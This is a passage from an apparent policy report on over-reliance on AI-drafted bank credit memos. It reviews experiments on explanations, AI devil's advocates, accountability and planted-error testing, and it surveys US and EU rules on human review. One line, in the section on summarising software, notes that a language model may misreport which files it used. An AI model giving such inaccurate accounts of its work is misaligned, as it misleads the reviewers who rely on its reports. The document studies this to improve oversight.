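It also matters whether people have the evidence as well as the explanation. The people who accepted 60% of the wrong answers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had the explanation but couldn't open the article. The researchers had also told the AI to justify each answer, while telling participants that a different AI would check it. Warren and colleagues gave everyone the evidence, and explanations then made no significant difference to over-reliance. People used 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts without an explanation, and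 32% or 39% with one, depending on its type. But explanations made people look at less evidence. The share who opened all of it fell from 83% to 55–57%.

Some results don't fit this theory neatly. On objective criteria, the MIT Solve screeners could have used GPT-4's reasons to check the application faster, yet the reasons didn't change how often they agreed with it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment with tutors and online workers, found that highlighting the relevant words in a text had no notable effect on over-reliance. An explanation seems to help only when it makes checking easy, and people still have to check. The loan and innovation studies also differed in their AI systems, tasks and participants, and nobody has varied the effort of checking within a real loan or deal review, so the theory is the best available explanation of their disagreement but remains unproven.

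For the packaging memo, it gives a usable test, which is that an explanation is worth including if it gives the reader something to check. "Leverage is comfortable because the company generates strong cash flow" sounds reasonable but gives the reader nothing to check. With "Leverage is 3.2, which is net debt of $76 million from the audited accounts divided by EBITDA of $23.75 million from management's forecast", anyone who knows the covenant can spot the mistake from the word "forecast".

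### What the summarising software can do

The software that drafts the memo can make most of these checks less work. It can start by listing the files it did not read. If it processed 14 of 17 files and failed on a scanned amendment to the credit agreement, that should be on the first page. The list should come from the system's processing log, because a language model may misreport which files it used. The software may also read a file without using it, so it should answer a specific question about each term on the bank's list just before it writes the risk assessment. Liu and Liu found that this kind of restatement worked.

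The memo could also mark each statement as a quotation ("net debt may not exceed 4.0 times EBITDA"), a calculation (3.8) or an inference (the owners would put in cash to prevent a breach). Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation matches the document word for word, and can redo a calculation. Reviewers can then spend their time on the inferences and on whether the calculations use the right inputs.

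Marking uncertainty is harder to do well. Warren and colleagues showed participants how certain the AI was of each verdict. Participants followed the AI 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels, so its certainty did not indicate whether a verdict was right. Explaining the uncertainty in words did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and some participants found the explanations confusing.

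A model's general statement of confidence could mislead a committee in the same way. Specific warnings should be more useful, such as "this figure comes from a scan" or "the accounts and the forecast give different EBITDA figures". They also have to be rare, because reviewers will soon ignore all the warnings if 40 of the 60 statements carry one.

The software can also prompt people to open a source, or show it to them first. *VArify* (2026) describes a food science tool that shows the retrieved evidence before the AI's answer. The paper leaves open whether this reduces the effort of checking or only moves it elsewhere. A bank's system could withhold the AI's proposed rating until the risk officer has entered the leverage limit from the agreement.

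AI developers' published guidelines for their models touch on reliance. Anthropic's constitution says that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and that Claude should not encourage more reliance than is in the person's interest. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models should express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and should do so more explicitly when the stakes are high.

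A model may not always meet these aims. In a bank, the user is the analyst who asks for the memo, but the people who rely on it most are the committee members, who never see the conversation. An analyst tidying up the draft may well delete "I could not confirm which EBITDA figure the covenant uses" because it looks unfinished. The bank can prevent this by giving unresolved questions their own section in the memo template and letting only the risk officer remove an entry.

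## Challenge, accountability and tests of the reviewers

A risk officer who has found the 5% margin in the credit agreement still has to raise it at a meeting where the chair may already have called the loan a simple renewal. An officer who has checked nothing can also sign the same form as one who spent an hour on the documents. A bank can deal with these problems by changing how the meeting runs and what reviewers are held accountable for, and it can test whether they catch errors.

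### Written views before the meeting

The easiest change is to have each member submit a short note with a provisional vote and the reasons for it, and to share the notes only after all of them have arrived. This stops members from adjusting their first view to match the chair's, but the memo can still influence them.

The note should therefore also include a question such as "What do you know about this borrower that isn't in the memo?" In the earlier example, each of five members knew a different worrying fact about the packaging company. With that question, the chair would have all five facts on one page before anyone spoke.

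The committee could also ask each member to state in the note what would change their vote. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) proposes a similar check for AI agents, on whether the work they hand back includes its "reversal condition". If a member writes "approve, unless leverage is above 3.5", the risk officer can check the leverage.

Members who write their notes before they see the AI's recommendation will probably over-rely on it less, but they may also ignore it when it is right. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found both effects when the AI's advice was delayed and shown selectively.

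The chair should probably speak last. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock of research on having to justify one's decisions. This usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to justify their decision, and when they didn't know their audience. Committee members do know their audience, but if the chair speaks last, they can give their views without knowing the chair's.

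### A person or a model as challenger

A committee can also name one member to argue against each proposal. According to the research that Chiang and colleagues review, a devil's advocate can improve a group's decisions, especially by asking open questions instead of declaring a position. But people are less persuasive when they argue for something they don't believe, and they may worry whether the group will still accept them.

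A factual task avoids some of this because the challenger doesn't have to pretend to oppose the loan. The challenger could spend an hour with the source documents and report one statement in the memo that they don't support or one fact that the memo omits. The challenger could also ask why a ratio uses next year's EBITDA.

Software can't lose standing in a group by disagreeing, so Chiang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the devil's advocate. In their 2024 experiment, 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a separate AI that was right in only about 56% of the cases. Each person made a prediction alone before the group discussion. The advocate argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority of the group. It either posted three short critiques at the start or replied to people throughout. Groups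 in the control condition had no advocate.

Only the version that argued against the AI throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate, by about 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval from just above zero to 0.27). This is weak evidence, because Chiang and colleagues compared four versions with the control group on three measures. Even if no version had any effect, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. A bank would mainly want an advocate to reduce how often groups follow wrong recommendations, and none of the versions did so significantly.

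Groups with the most successful version also talked for longer and rated their teammates' information as less useful than the control group did (3.8 versus 4.4 out of 5). Some participants got annoyed when an advocate repeated itself or kept asking about facts that weren't in the defendant's profile. But in a credit committee, a question about missing facts might be an advocate's most useful contribution.

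An advocate that always objects will also object to correct views. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Each person chose a category, got help from an AI and then chose again. The AI had one of three roles:

- As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted words for and against it.
- As an analyser, it gave evidence for and against every category and marked the two likeliest, without recommending either.
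- As a devil's advocate, it gave only evidence against the person's choice and pointed to an alternative, even if its own prediction matched that choice.

People working alone were right about 80% of the time. With AI, they made the best decisions when it acted as a recommender if it was 90% accurate, and as an analyser if it was 65% accurate. At 65%, the analyser's advantage was significant only over the devil's advocate.

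The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance compared with the analyser when the AI's accuracy was high, and compared with the recommender when it was low. But it increased under-reliance at both levels, probably because it made people doubt answers that they and the AI had both got right. People were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate.

The over-reliance result for the better AI is based on only two items, because an AI that is 90% accurate gets two of 20 wrong. Ma and colleagues also counted any wrong final answer on those two items as over-reliance, even in the roles where the AI never stated its own answer. The rise in under-reliance is more believable because it is based on the 18 items the AI got right.

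The analyser seems the better model for a credit memo. The software could set out the best evidence for renewing the loan on the old terms, for changing the terms and for declining it, with page numbers for each. A committee could reserve the devil's advocate for decisions where wrongly approving a loan would cost far more than wrongly rejecting it.

An AI challenger may also help junior members, who have the most to lose by objecting. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a test of one in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior participant said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought the AI wasn't worth the extra effort if the outcome would be the same anyway.

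*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two ways of using AI to support junior members who disagree with the group. In one, the AI writes its own counterarguments. In the other, the junior member can also privately send the AI an objection, which it rewords and presents as its own. The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere, but relaying objections often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied, despite the anonymity.

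The advocate in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) addresses one participant at a time. It is instructed to name the group's current favourite, pick a rival and argue for that rival using the participant's own information, in at most 75 words and without making anything up. A committee could use the same design to bring out facts that only one member knows.

### What reviewers have to answer for

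Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, again with students who flew simulated flights with a computer aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not held accountable. They also checked the aid against other information more often, without taking noticeably longer to respond. Holding students accountable for speed did not bring the same benefit. A bank that judges its credit officers by how quickly they clear proposals is therefore probably holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

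The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to justify their use of the automation in an interview after a simulated flight. They told others that the data-collection computer had broken down, and pointed the video camera away from them. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. But regardless of group, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors of omission.

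That second result is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The first may have occurred because airline pilots already feel responsible for a flight, so expecting an interview adds little. Senior credit officers may be more like the pilots than the students. If so, a new form to sign won't change much, and a bank would do better to give officers the time and documents to do what they already feel they should.

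There is still little recent research on accountability and AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered a trial that will run until December 2027. Participants forecast demand for products, and either they or a separate analytics team answer for the AI's errors. The researchers measure reliance as:

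weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI's forecast − first forecast)

If an analyst expects EBITDA of $20 million, the AI forecasts $24 million and the analyst settles on $23 million, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.75. A second experiment will vary who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors the participant's performance and whether the participant can challenge the AI's output. A bank can also set these three conditions separately. At present, an analyst may well get the blame for a wrong ratio without being able to send the memo back.

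Accountability could also make reviewers too critical. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla reason that people who expect to answer for a decision analyse information more critically. They may then give an algorithm less credit for being right 95% of the time because they are thinking about the other 5%.

### A signature and an explanation

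Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation set in advance, from accountability, a readiness to explain what one did. A signature on the packaging memo shows who is responsible for the decision, but not whether that person opened the credit agreement.

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested the effect of requiring people to explain their decisions, using 129 students at a US university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and got eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were sound, and the researchers had instructed the model to make the other four faulty, for instance by citing invented studies or misinterpreting a possible result. Half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, much like a sign-off. The other half also had to write a brief reason each time.

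| | Accept or reject only | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students accepted far fewer faulty suggestions when they gave written reasons, and the small rise in rejections of sound ones (second row) was not significant. Few other ways of reducing over-reliance have achieved both. However, among students who didn't accept everything, the median time was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without.

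Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted faulty suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable" and "stronger evidence", and some rejected several suggestions for the same reason, "Not really necessary". Tao and colleagues therefore can't tell how the requirement worked. It may have slowed students down or made rejecting suggestions feel more normal, without making them think much harder. Reviewers who write 100 explanations a year could also learn to produce them without thinking, which a single class exercise wouldn't show.

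Some evidence also counts against a duty to explain. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments, without AI, in which people had to justify some of their judgements, chosen at random. The justified judgements were no more accurate than the others, but people were less confident in them. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated advertising meeting that illustrates how managers who have to justify themselves to different parts of a company may each defend the approach their own side prefers, which makes agreement harder. On a credit committee, the head of lending and the chief risk officer could easily do the same.

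A narrow question should work better than a request for general reasons. A reviewer can easily write "I am satisfied with leverage" without opening the source documents, but "Leverage is 3.8 against a limit of 4.0, from page 87 of the agreement and the audited accounts" is much harder to invent, and a colleague can check it in a minute. A bank could ask for three or four such answers per loan and not require them for the rest of the memo.

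### Planted errors and airport X-rays

Most banks don't know what share of memo errors their reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many errors the memos contained. They could find out by planting errors, as in the test suggested earlier for measuring reliance on a summary. Someone outside the review team would prepare a test memo from an old loan file and keep a sealed list of the planted errors.

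Airports have run similar tests for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported on threat image projection, a system that the US aviation regulator was introducing at checkpoints. The system inserts pictures of guns and other threats into the X-ray images of real bags and records how the screener responds. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to suggestions for testing radar operators and industrial inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

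People are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare, and projected threat images make screeners see them more often. Screeners also learn immediately whether they were right about a projected image, which almost never happens with real bags. Credit reviewers are in a similar position, since most memos contain no serious error and a missed error may not come to light for years.

The results have helped researchers learn when attention fails. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study of checkpoint data in which screeners began to detect fewer items after ten minutes when the workload was high. A bank could check whether its reviewers similarly miss more errors in the last memo of a long afternoon.

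These works support using projected images to measure screeners' performance more strongly than using them to reduce inattention. They don't establish that screeners who see the images later catch more real weapons, which are too rare to count easily.

The images also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists some that don't, such as a bomb that seems to float or an object that passes through the heel of a shoe. Errors planted in a memo can be unrealistic too. If the bank changes leverage to 3.2 in one paragraph but leaves 3.8 in the table below, reviewers can find the mistake without opening any other document.

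Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, but another 20 errors could easily have given a different figure. With p for the catch rate, n for the number of errors and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of roughly 39% to 78%, so the bank can't tell whether its reviewers catch most errors or fewer than half. With 120 caught out of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. Ranking two analysts on 20 errors each would be unfair. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends that airports combine enough data and use a large, representative set of items before judging anyone.

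The overall catch rate can also hide the most useful result, which is how the rate differs by type of error. Suppose ten of the 20 errors were wrong figures and ten were missing facts, and reviewers caught nine of the wrong figures but only three of the missing facts. The overall rate is still 60%, but a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The bank now knows that its reviewers are good at checking the memo's contents but often fail to notice missing facts.

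Planted errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain:

estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors caught

If reviewers who catch 60% of planted errors find six real errors in a batch of memos, there were probably about ten, and four got through. Using the ends of the interval for the catch rate instead of 60% gives a total of between 8 and 15. The estimate is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

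No planted error should reach a real decision. Old loans are the safest test material, and reviewers should see the answers as soon as they finish. The drawback is that reviewers who know they are being tested try harder, so their scores are more likely to be too high than too low. A bank that plants errors in live drafts to avoid this needs a system that blocks the memo from going to the committee until someone has removed every planted error.

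Warning reviewers about AI errors is easier than testing them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But all of Tao's students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the faulty suggestions. Experiencing failures may work better than being warned about them. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who had met failures of the automation during training were less complacent than people who had only heard that failures could happen. However, Beck's crowdworkers did no better after starting with three wrong figures, so a few planted errors may not be enough.

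### Reading the override record

Many firms already record overrides. A low override rate does not prove that the software is good or that reviewers approve whatever it produces. In the table, the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and reviewers override 20 of them, a rate of 2%.

| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides that corrected one | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, alert reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 |
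| Poor software, passive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Good software, poor judgement | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Raees and Papangelis note that people who accept everything from an accurate system can perform well while merely complying with it. A target for overrides would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

The record is more useful if it includes the reviewer's view before seeing the recommendation, the reason for the override and the page that supports it. The bank should also have someone reassess a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted, using the source documents and without seeing the AI's answer. If that person finds no errors in 50 cases, the true error rate among accepted recommendations could still be as high as about 6%, but the bank can rule out the scenario in the second row of the table.

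The software can compare its first draft of each memo with the version that went to the committee. If only the commas changed across 30 loans, the drafts deserve a closer look.

### Waiting for results

It seems natural to judge a review process by how the loans and investments turn out. For investments, this takes far too long. The number of deals a firm needs under each of two processes to tell them apart is about:

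n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of returns and δ is the improvement the firm hopes to detect, at 5% significance and 80% power. Suppose a venture fund's deals return 2.0 times the money invested on average, with a standard deviation of 4 because a few return a lot and most return little. To detect an improvement to 2.5 times, the fund would need about 1,000 deals under each process, which would take about 100 years per process at ten deals a year.

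Single outcomes are also misleading. If the packaging company has a good year, a loan that the committee approved on a wrong ratio will look like a success. Another borrower may default because of a fire that no memo writer could have predicted. Praising the committee for the first loan and punishing it for the second would not teach its members to review better.

Firms learn faster by checking the memo's claims. After 12 months, a bank can compare forecast EBITDA with the accounts, see whether the company breached its covenant, and ask whether the committee knew how close the company was to a breach. A wrong forecast doesn't always mean the review was bad, but it usually was if the memo left out a fact that was in the file.

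### The price of more review

Every additional check takes time, and a borrower that has to wait two more weeks for an answer may go to another bank. More challenges also mean more false alarms. Suppose five in 100 memos have a serious error, and a challenger objects to 80% of the faulty memos and 20% of the sound ones. That makes four useful objections and 19 false alarms, so only about one objection in six is right. Members will soon start to discount the challenger's objections, including the four useful ones.

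A challenger who has to object every time will run out of real objections and turn to ritual ones, such as asking whether the team has "considered the downside". It would be better to let the challenger report that the figures were right and say which ones. Otherwise the committee may add conditions to a good loan just to show that it listened.

Review should therefore vary with the size of the decision and how easily the firm can reverse it. This is an inference from the evidence, and no experiment has tested it on a committee. A rough value for a review step is:

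value = p × c × L × (1 − r) − cost

Here p is the chance of a serious error, c is the chance that the step catches it, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and r is the share of that loss the firm could avoid by changing its decision later.

In the packaging example, a wrong ratio costs the bank $200,000 a year in interest, or $600,000 over three years. If there is a 1% chance of an error and an 80% chance that a challenge session catches it, the session saves an expected $4,800 when the terms are fixed for three years. If the bank can reset the interest rate after a year, it can avoid two-thirds of the loss without the session, so the expected saving falls to $1,600. Five people meeting for three hours at $120 an hour each cost $1,800, so the session saves more than it costs only when the terms are fixed.

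| Decision | Review that might suit it |
|---|---|
| A $200,000 overdraft that the bank can cancel at any time | One reviewer, a fixed list of terms and occasional random checks |
| $500,000 for shares in a start-up | A second person's written view, formed without the AI's recommendation |
| A $40 million loan with regular covenant tests | A risk officer who reads the documents first, written views from all members and specific explanations for the main terms |
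| A $300 million purchase of a company | The same, plus a named challenger with time to read the file and an AI analysis of each option |

The bank needs the right facts even to choose a row. A loan is easier to reverse if it has a covenant that lets the bank reopen the terms, but the committee can't know this if the memo omits the covenant. Before the bank decides how much review a loan gets, someone should therefore check the credit agreement to confirm what the bank could do if things went wrong.

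## What regulators ask of human review

Neither US nor EU regulators seem to have written a rule specifically for AI-drafted committee papers, but several general rules apply or nearly apply to them. Some are laws that regulators can enforce, and others are guidance on good practice, which banks don't have to follow. The table applies the main ones to the AI-drafted memo on the packaging company's $40 million loan.

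| Rule | Status | Does it apply to the packaging memo? |
|---|---|---|
| US safety-and-soundness standards | Enforceable | Yes, whoever or whatever wrote it |
| US model-risk guidance of April 2026 | Guidance | No, except to a statistical credit rating in the memo |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | Guide for examiners | Yes, but it creates no duties for the bank |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Binding now | Yes, if the bank is in the EU |
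| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Binding on credit tools from December 2027 | No, because the borrower is a company |
| Duties of US investment advisers | Binding | Only if a fund makes the loan instead of the bank |

Under the safety-and-soundness standards in the OCC's regulations, which don't mention AI, a national bank should consider a borrower's overall financial condition before it commits to lend, and its loan documents should support an informed decision. The OCC can require a bank that falls short to submit a plan for fixing the problem. One covenant missing from an AI summary probably wouldn't lead to that, but a pattern of such omissions might, and the bank couldn't excuse itself by blaming the software.

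### The model-risk guidance of April 2026

In April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise US banks replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger of losing money by relying on a model's output. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version is FIL-15-2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

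The guidance doesn't cover AI summaries. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A system that estimates the packaging company's probability of default would count, but a paragraph about the company's customers would not. The leverage ratio wouldn't count either, because the agencies exclude simple arithmetic. In a footnote, they also exclude generative AI, and AI agents that carry out tasks themselves, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to choose controls for these tools through its risk management.

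A memo could therefore contain a default probability from a model the bank has validated, followed by an unvalidated AI-written explanation.

A bank could still choose to apply the same methods to its memo software. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe three parts of validation. The first checks whether the design makes sense. For memo software, this would include checking whether splitting a credit agreement separates a covenant from its definitions. The second compares output with real outcomes, and the equivalent for a summary would be comparing its statements with the source documents. The third is monitoring, which would mean repeating the tests when the vendor changes the underlying model. The agencies expect banks to validate vendors' products too, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

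The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank criticise a model and get it changed. These experts challenge the model, whereas a risk officer who questions the packaging memo is challenging the loan. A bank could therefore challenge its models very well and still have committee members who accept whatever is in the memo. The agencies warn that even a sound model can be risky if people misuse it, and they advise users to supplement its output with other analysis, but they don't ask banks to measure how often users notice that the output is wrong.

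The guidance isn't binding, even for models within its scope, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

### What examiners asked about in 2026

Bank examiners have been asking about generative AI. According to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending. They ask what data a tool can access, how the bank supervises vendors, how people oversee the tool, who has authority to intervene, and whether the bank can shut it down. One source said that AI now comes up in every examination. As of June, examiners were still gathering information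 and had not started telling banks what to do.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

In November, the OCC (2026) published the most detailed federal document, a framework for its own examiners. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but covers ordinary AI tools, including those for credit decisions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework sets no requirements for banks but gives them an idea of what examiners may consider.

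The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves the output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the practical ability to step in. A committee that votes on an AI-drafted memo is in the loop by this definition, even if no member has opened the credit agreement.

The OCC suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more damage. Its example is a simple program that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. That makes sense for most drafting, but a credit memo is also an internal draft, and the packaging memo could lead the bank to lend $40 million on the wrong terms.

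The OCC also lets banks consider how much human oversight a tool gets when they classify its risk. A bank might reason that a committee approves every loan, so the memo software is low-risk and needs little testing. The low rating would then depend on the committee's ability to catch errors, which nobody has tested. A bank can avoid this by first rating the software as if nobody would review its output, then lowering the rating only if it has evidence that the review works.

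### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

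This describes the problem with AI summaries well, but it won't apply to most committee papers. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings, except to detect fraud. The packaging company is a legal person, so a loan to it and a fund's decision to buy it both fall outside the category. The boundary is less clear for small firms. If the owner personally guarantees the loan and the bank uses AI to assess the owner's finances, that assessment could well be high-risk even though the corporate loan isn't.

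The start date for these duties has also moved, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit tools and other stand-alone high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The European Union made the change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

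The same regulation weakened a duty that does reach corporate lenders. Article 4 used to require organisations that use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of that literacy. A training course would probably meet this requirement, but the trial with physicians in Pakistan suggests that training doesn't guarantee people will catch errors.

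### Investment advisers and funds

In the US, managers of private equity and private credit funds are investment advisers, and they owe the fund, their client, a duty of care under the Investment Advisers Act. In a 2019 interpretation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote that this duty includes investigating an investment well enough not to base advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The duty therefore extends to omissions. If a private credit fund lent to the packaging company based on a memo that omitted the covenant, the manager couldn't pass the duty on to the software vendor.

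The standard requires a reasonable investigation, so missing a fact isn't automatically a breach. A manager whose analyst read the credit agreement but misunderstood one clause is in a stronger position than one whose team never opened it. The standard doesn't specify how much of an AI summary someone has to check, which leaves firms to decide what is reasonable before a dispute arises.

SEC rules also require registered advisers to keep written communications they send or receive about recommendations and advice, generally for five years. The rules would normally cover a memo sent to an outside investor, but it is less clear whether they cover an internal draft or an analyst's instructions to a chatbot. A cautious firm would keep the source documents, the software's first draft, the final memo and the changes between them, although few firms keep such records. Even complete records would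 show only what the software wrote and what people changed, not whether anyone compared the memo with the credit agreement.

The SEC also requires registered advisers to have written compliance policies and to review at least once a year whether those policies are adequate and working. If a firm's policy requires analysts to check AI-drafted memos, the firm has a reason to find out whether those checks catch errors. But the rule doesn't specify a test, and a firm might only confirm that every memo has a signature.

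### Whether the reviewer can find the error

Suppose two banks each produce 300 AI-drafted memos a year, 15 of which contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors at the first bank and 20% at the second, so three get through at the first and 12 at the second. Both banks can truthfully tell an examiner that a qualified person approves every memo before the committee votes.

None of these rules would clearly require the second bank to discover its problem. Article 14 comes closest, because it says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a reviewer who misses 80% of errors arguably isn't doing that. But being aware of automation bias is different from resisting it, and the article sets no minimum detection rate. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone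 acts on it, but it doesn't require evidence that they can spot a false match.

This may change before December 2027. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), official standards will set out how developers can comply, and those who follow them will be presumed compliant. The standards could include trials in which users have to find errors, or an on-screen warning could be enough. The choice would directly affect only high-risk systems, but vendors that sell the same software for consumer and corporate lending might well use one design for both.

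In the US, the OCC's framework has the most promising structure. It treats human review as a control and has a separate heading, "Assurance", for evidence that controls keep working. Although the framework offers only suggested questions, these two features give an examiner good grounds to ask for evidence about the reviewers as well as the software.

The framework's own footnotes illustrate the difference. The OCC discloses that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Readers can't tell what that person checked or whether they found any mistakes. Most banks could make the same statement about their credit memos today.

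### Flexible principles or tested reviewers

Regulators have good reasons not to write detailed rules yet. Sources in the Reuters report said AI is developing much faster than regulators can learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance could soon be out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out of the April guidance for this reason, not because banks can do without governance. It adds that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. A rule that made AI memos too troublesome could push a bank back to human-written ones, which can also omit covenants.

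A bank that tests its reviewers would need about 200 planted errors to measure their catch rate reasonably precisely. With one error per old memo and an hour to review each, the test would take 200 hours and cost $24,000 at $120 an hour. A large bank can easily afford this, but a community bank that makes 30 commercial loans a year would spend far more time on test memos than on real ones.

A bank could also easily manipulate a required catch rate. Beck's participants were far better at catching some kinds of error than others, so a bank could make the same reviewers pass or fail by choosing which errors to plant. Nobody has shown that lenders that test their reviewers make better loans.

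The opposing worry is that flexible rules leave banks to solve a problem they can't see. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have started to worry about staff who stop noticing mistakes because the AI is usually right. The experiments on professionals support this concern. A rule that only requires a human reviewer may even do harm if the committee takes the reviewer's approval as proof that the memo is sound.

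Regulators could require banks to show that their reviewers catch errors, without dictating how. An examiner could ask a bank, "How do you know that your reviewers would notice if this memo were wrong or left something out?" A large bank might answer with results from tests that used planted errors, and a small one with a few old memos that an outsider had compared with the source documents. Supervisors could pool results from several small banks to get a usable sample. Examiners could keep asking the same question as the software changed.

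This wouldn't need a new law. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have some of the tools to make sure these systems operate safely. It is less certain what they can do about a poor answer. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. While those policies remain, an examiner who finds that a bank has never tested its reviewers may be unable to object until the bank makes a bad loan.
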